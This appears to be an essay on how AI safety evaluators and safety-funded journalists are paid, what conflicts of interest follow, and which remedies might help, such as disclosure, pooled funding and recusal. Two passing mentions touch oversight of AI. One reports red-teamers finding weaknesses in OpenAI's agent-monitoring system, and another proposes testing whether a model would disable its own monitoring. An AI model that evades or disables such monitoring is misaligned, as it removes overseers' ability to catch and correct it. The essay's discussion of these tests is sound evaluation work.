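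This worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). But the doctors' suspicion was reasonable, since company-funded trials do tend to favour the sponsor's product. The size of disclosure's effect on the doctors is less certain. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes that they knew the study was about funding disclosure, which could have made them pay more attention to it.

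Two later trials found less suspicion. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial, found no evidence that these disclosures had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented drug equally reliable whether or not they knew that a company had paid for it. Psychiatrists who received money or visits from drug companies found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. People's own ties can affect whom they trust, so an investor in AI and a donor to a safety group may react differently to the same disclosure.

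None of these experiments isolates the effect of accusing a safety organisation of seeking money or influence. To do that, researchers could give three groups the same report on an AI model. They would tell the first group who funded the report, tell the second group who funded it and that critics call the organisation self-interested, and tell the third group neither. Any difference between the first two groups would be the effect of the accusation.

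### Opinion after the attacks of September 2026

Concern about AI kept rising while the White House and its allies were attacking safety advocates. Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who reported after Jacob Coxon's resignation that the importance voters gave to AI had risen as much in a week as in the previous year. Sixty-four percent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

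These figures suggest that the accusations didn't reassure people about AI, but they don't show whether the accusations damaged trust in the organisations. A voter could become more afraid of AI and also decide that METR is too close to Anthropic. The break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's warning were in the news at the same time, so a fall in trust would be hard to attribute to the accusations. A useful poll would have asked the same people how much they trusted named organisations before and after the accusations, and whether they had seen the accusations.

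### METR's money and access

Trust matters most to independent evaluators, because companies could test their own models if nobody cared who did the testing. METR, one such evaluator, relies on donations and a small contract from the European AI Office. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. It received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a joint funding initiative (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months (METR, *Updates*).

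METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* rules out donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. METR used to be less strict. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a forum post that it was open to donations from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The stricter rule now excludes a large source of potential donations, since Anthropic's employees have a great deal of money to give away.

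Kevin Bass, one of the commentators who attacked safety groups in September, claimed that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". Bass (2026) argues that METR can't risk harming Anthropic because Dustin Moskovitz put more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, which funds much of the safety field. Bass's post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

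This is partly accurate. Moskovitz has said that his Anthropic shares are "entirely in our foundation". But the figure of over $7 billion is based on an upper limit, Forbes's estimate that the stake was at most 0.8% of the company. METR's published list of donors includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though there may be an indirect connection. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, reports that METR's latest funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

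If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it makes up about 14% of the total, which is enough to matter but far from most of the money. The donor list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't use it to work out how much of METR's money comes from people with Anthropic shares.

Bass's theory is also hard to test. He thinks the network profits both from fear of AI and from Anthropic's growth, so he could attribute either a frightening or a reassuring report on Anthropic to financial motives.

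METR's dependence on developers for access to their models is better documented than its dependence on Anthropic's investors. Of the 15 evaluation reports METR lists in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, only three were done without the developer's cooperation, and all three covered Chinese models that anyone could download. To evaluate an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, METR needs the company's permission.

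METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how this affected the group's work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR let any company drop out silently before approving the use of its private information. It also set a fairly high bar for objecting when companies removed details. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, though they did have that right for some earlier ones.

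These compromises all made the report easier on the companies, whereas critics usually accuse safety groups of exaggerating. METR has still published bad news. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

Evaluators have since gained deeper access, though it may be more fragile. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive access similar to that of its own employees. Gyges objects that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can expel METR's staff at any time, whereas a bank can't expel a government supervisor.

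Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. If the two are right, an evaluator with independent funding could still miss problems because employees are afraid to mention them.

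### Redwood, SaferAI and the Center for AI Safety

Redwood helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in while funded largely by a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers, according to The Next Web. Greenblatt is now on METR's staff list, so Redwood and METR are less separate than readers of their joint report might assume.

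Redwood's tax filings show how uneven such an income can be. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports revenue of $10 million in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, when Redwood spent $2.9 million. Charities often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive it, so the drop doesn't mean Redwood's donors had stopped supporting it. But an organisation with this pattern of income has good reason to care what its main funder thinks.

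It is less clear how that would have influenced the investigation. Coefficient's main donors have a foundation that owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Any influence from this would presumably have made Redwood harsher on OpenAI, yet OpenAI brought Redwood in. Coefficient's Alexander Berger told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". In any case, Hugging Face can check the main facts against its own records.

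SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, despite its ties to Anthropic through its main donor, Jaan Tallinn. SaferAI scores twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. It has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, but Anthropic has consistently ranked first. The lower scores are weaker evidence of independence than they look, because a biased rater could lower every company's score and still rank its favourite first. A better check would be to have people with no connection to Tallinn score the same companies on the published criteria.

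The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, got nearly half of its operating revenue for 2022 and 2023 from Coefficient. Nirit Weiss-Blatt reported a share of over 90% in Techdirt, but the two figures may cover different years or kinds of income. Even at the lower share, losing Coefficient would be hard on the group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, has also supported it, so two of its main funders have ties to early investors in Anthropic.

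### Journalism paid for by the same donors

Some of the same donors also fund reporting on AI through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Coefficient has given Tarbell more than $4.7 million, according to Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Tarbell. In October 2026 Tarbell announced $10 million in grants for newsrooms. The first two were $250,000 for a reporting team at NPR, the American public radio network, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a podcast made with NPR. Tarbell also pays stipends of $60,000 to $110,000 to reporters at outlets such as the Los Angeles Times, CNBC and Scientific American.

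Some recipients tell their audience about the funding. At least two episodes of the podcast credited Tarbell at the end, and a writer at The Dispatch mentions its support in his biographical note. Readers of other outlets may not know that a reporter's salary comes from a fund whose donors think AI could be catastrophic.

Under the *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) of Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, articles about its funders must disclose the connection, and funders can't choose or review stories. Reporters may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company, but reporters don't have to disclose friendships.

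These rules don't cover a company that competes or quarrels with one the funders have invested in. In November 2026, Transformer's editor called for Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign. Huang had argued publicly with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The article had no funding note because Nvidia isn't a funder. Critics thought Transformer should have told readers that its main funder was connected to early investors in Anthropic. It would be hard to write a rule that covers every such rivalry, but an outlet could easily put a standard line about its funding on every article.

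Freedom Bunker concedes that no grant record connects money to a particular article, and Tarbell says donors have no editorial control. Tarbell could still influence coverage by choosing which reporters and projects to fund. Comparing articles by fellows and rejected applicants, from before and after the fellowship, would show whether the money changed what fellows wrote or went to people who already wrote that way.

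### Remedies

Organisations can reduce these problems in several ways, but each remedy deals with only some of them.

| Remedy | Harm it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers don't know about a tie | The bias itself |
| Refusing company money | A company pays for a favourable report | Dependence on access and on donors who own shares |
| Many funders | One donor can close an organisation | Opinions that the donors share |
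| Public or pooled funding | An evaluator fears losing a client or donor | Pressure from politicians |
| Recusal | Friendships and job offers affect a judgement | The narrow outlook of a small field |
| Open data | Mistakes and selective reporting go unnoticed | Questions that nobody paid to study |
| Joint work with sceptics | Researchers share the same blind spots | Honest disagreement |

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, students guessed how much money was in jars of coins. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret, and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The students didn't discount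 the advice enough to make up for this, and they guessed higher with disclosure than without it.

The advisers may have exaggerated because they felt the warning left them free to, or to make up for the discount they expected. But they were anonymous and had no reputation to protect. A safety organisation that publishes every month has more to lose if someone catches it exaggerating. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* also cites a 2005 review which concluded that conflicts of interest work subconsciously, so disclosing them doesn't remove the bias.

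Disclosure is still worth having, because without it outsiders can't apply any other test. A good model is *Financial Transparency* by MATS, a training programme, which lists the date and exact amount of each donation, including two from Coefficient in 2025 that total about $15.5 million. It also values the free access MATS received from OpenAI at $120,000. METR acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens", the units in which companies sell the use of their models, but doesn't give their value in its account of its funding. Gyges says they are worth millions. If METR published an estimate, readers could see whether the tokens are a modest research aid or closer to an income.

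**Refusing company money** removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but someone else then has to pay. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better.

Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion and could easily survive losing a contract worth $200 million a year, but such a contract might still influence the staff who manage it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen overlooked signs of fraud at Enron, which also paid it for consulting. Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was a very important client to the partners who handled its account.

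**Having many funders** would make it easier for an organisation to survive a disagreement with any one of them. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform, as saying the field has "effectively one big funder". Coefficient turned down his request for $1 million. In a field with ten large funders, he could have tried the other nine. But if all ten had made their money from Anthropic shares, or all expected the same catastrophe, he might have got the same answer from each.

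**Public and pooled funding** have the best experimental support. In Kesselheim's study, doctors had the most confidence in government-funded trials, according to NEJM Clinician. Stronger evidence comes from Gujarat in India, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some factories for a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

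The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pool contributed by itself. It is still a useful model for AI. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and someone other than the developers could choose the evaluator. The developer being tested could no longer punish a harsh report by hiring a friendlier firm.

Government funding can expose evaluators to political pressure. An administration hostile to safety advocates might cut an evaluator's budget, and one that wants a national champion might prefer a reassuring report. Public money also isn't always separate from private donors. The US National Science Foundation, for example, ran a $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Coefficient.

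**Recusal** deals with personal ties, which are common in a field where people change jobs often and know each other socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published an independence standard called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in it. For example, the standard covers evaluators who currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but not those who recently left or are hoping for a job there.

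He cites one person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 while in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet could correctly answer "No" to the question about employment. He also cites another METR researcher who contributed to a report covering OpenAI shortly after leaving the company. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks contributors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

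Strict recusal could leave a small evaluation group without enough people who understand the systems. American heart associations let experts with a relevant tie to a company discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations their tie affects, a compromise that might also suit AI safety. An evaluator negotiating for a job with the company under test should probably not take part at all, because the company could directly reward them for a mild report.

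**Open data** lets readers judge the work instead of the funder, which is what Kesselheim and colleagues wanted. It works well for tests of models that anyone can use, but less well inside companies, where some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, according to Anthropic. An evaluator can still publish its methods and state in advance which tests it will run, so that nobody can quietly drop an unwelcome result.

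Independence and openness don't guarantee that a test measures the right thing, because some problems with testing exist whoever pays for it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood says it is very hard to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

**Joint work with sceptics** is the remedy most directly aimed at selection, because it brings in people whom safety donors wouldn't normally hire. Collaboration between METR and Redwood doesn't count, because they share too many assumptions and acquaintances. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to find out why. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

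Eight weeks of discussion barely brought the two groups closer, so projects like this are unlikely to produce agreement about the overall danger, but they could do better with narrower questions. If a sceptic helped design a test of whether an AI model would disable its own monitoring, and agreed beforehand what result would count as worrying, a worrying result would be much harder to blame on the safety group's donors.
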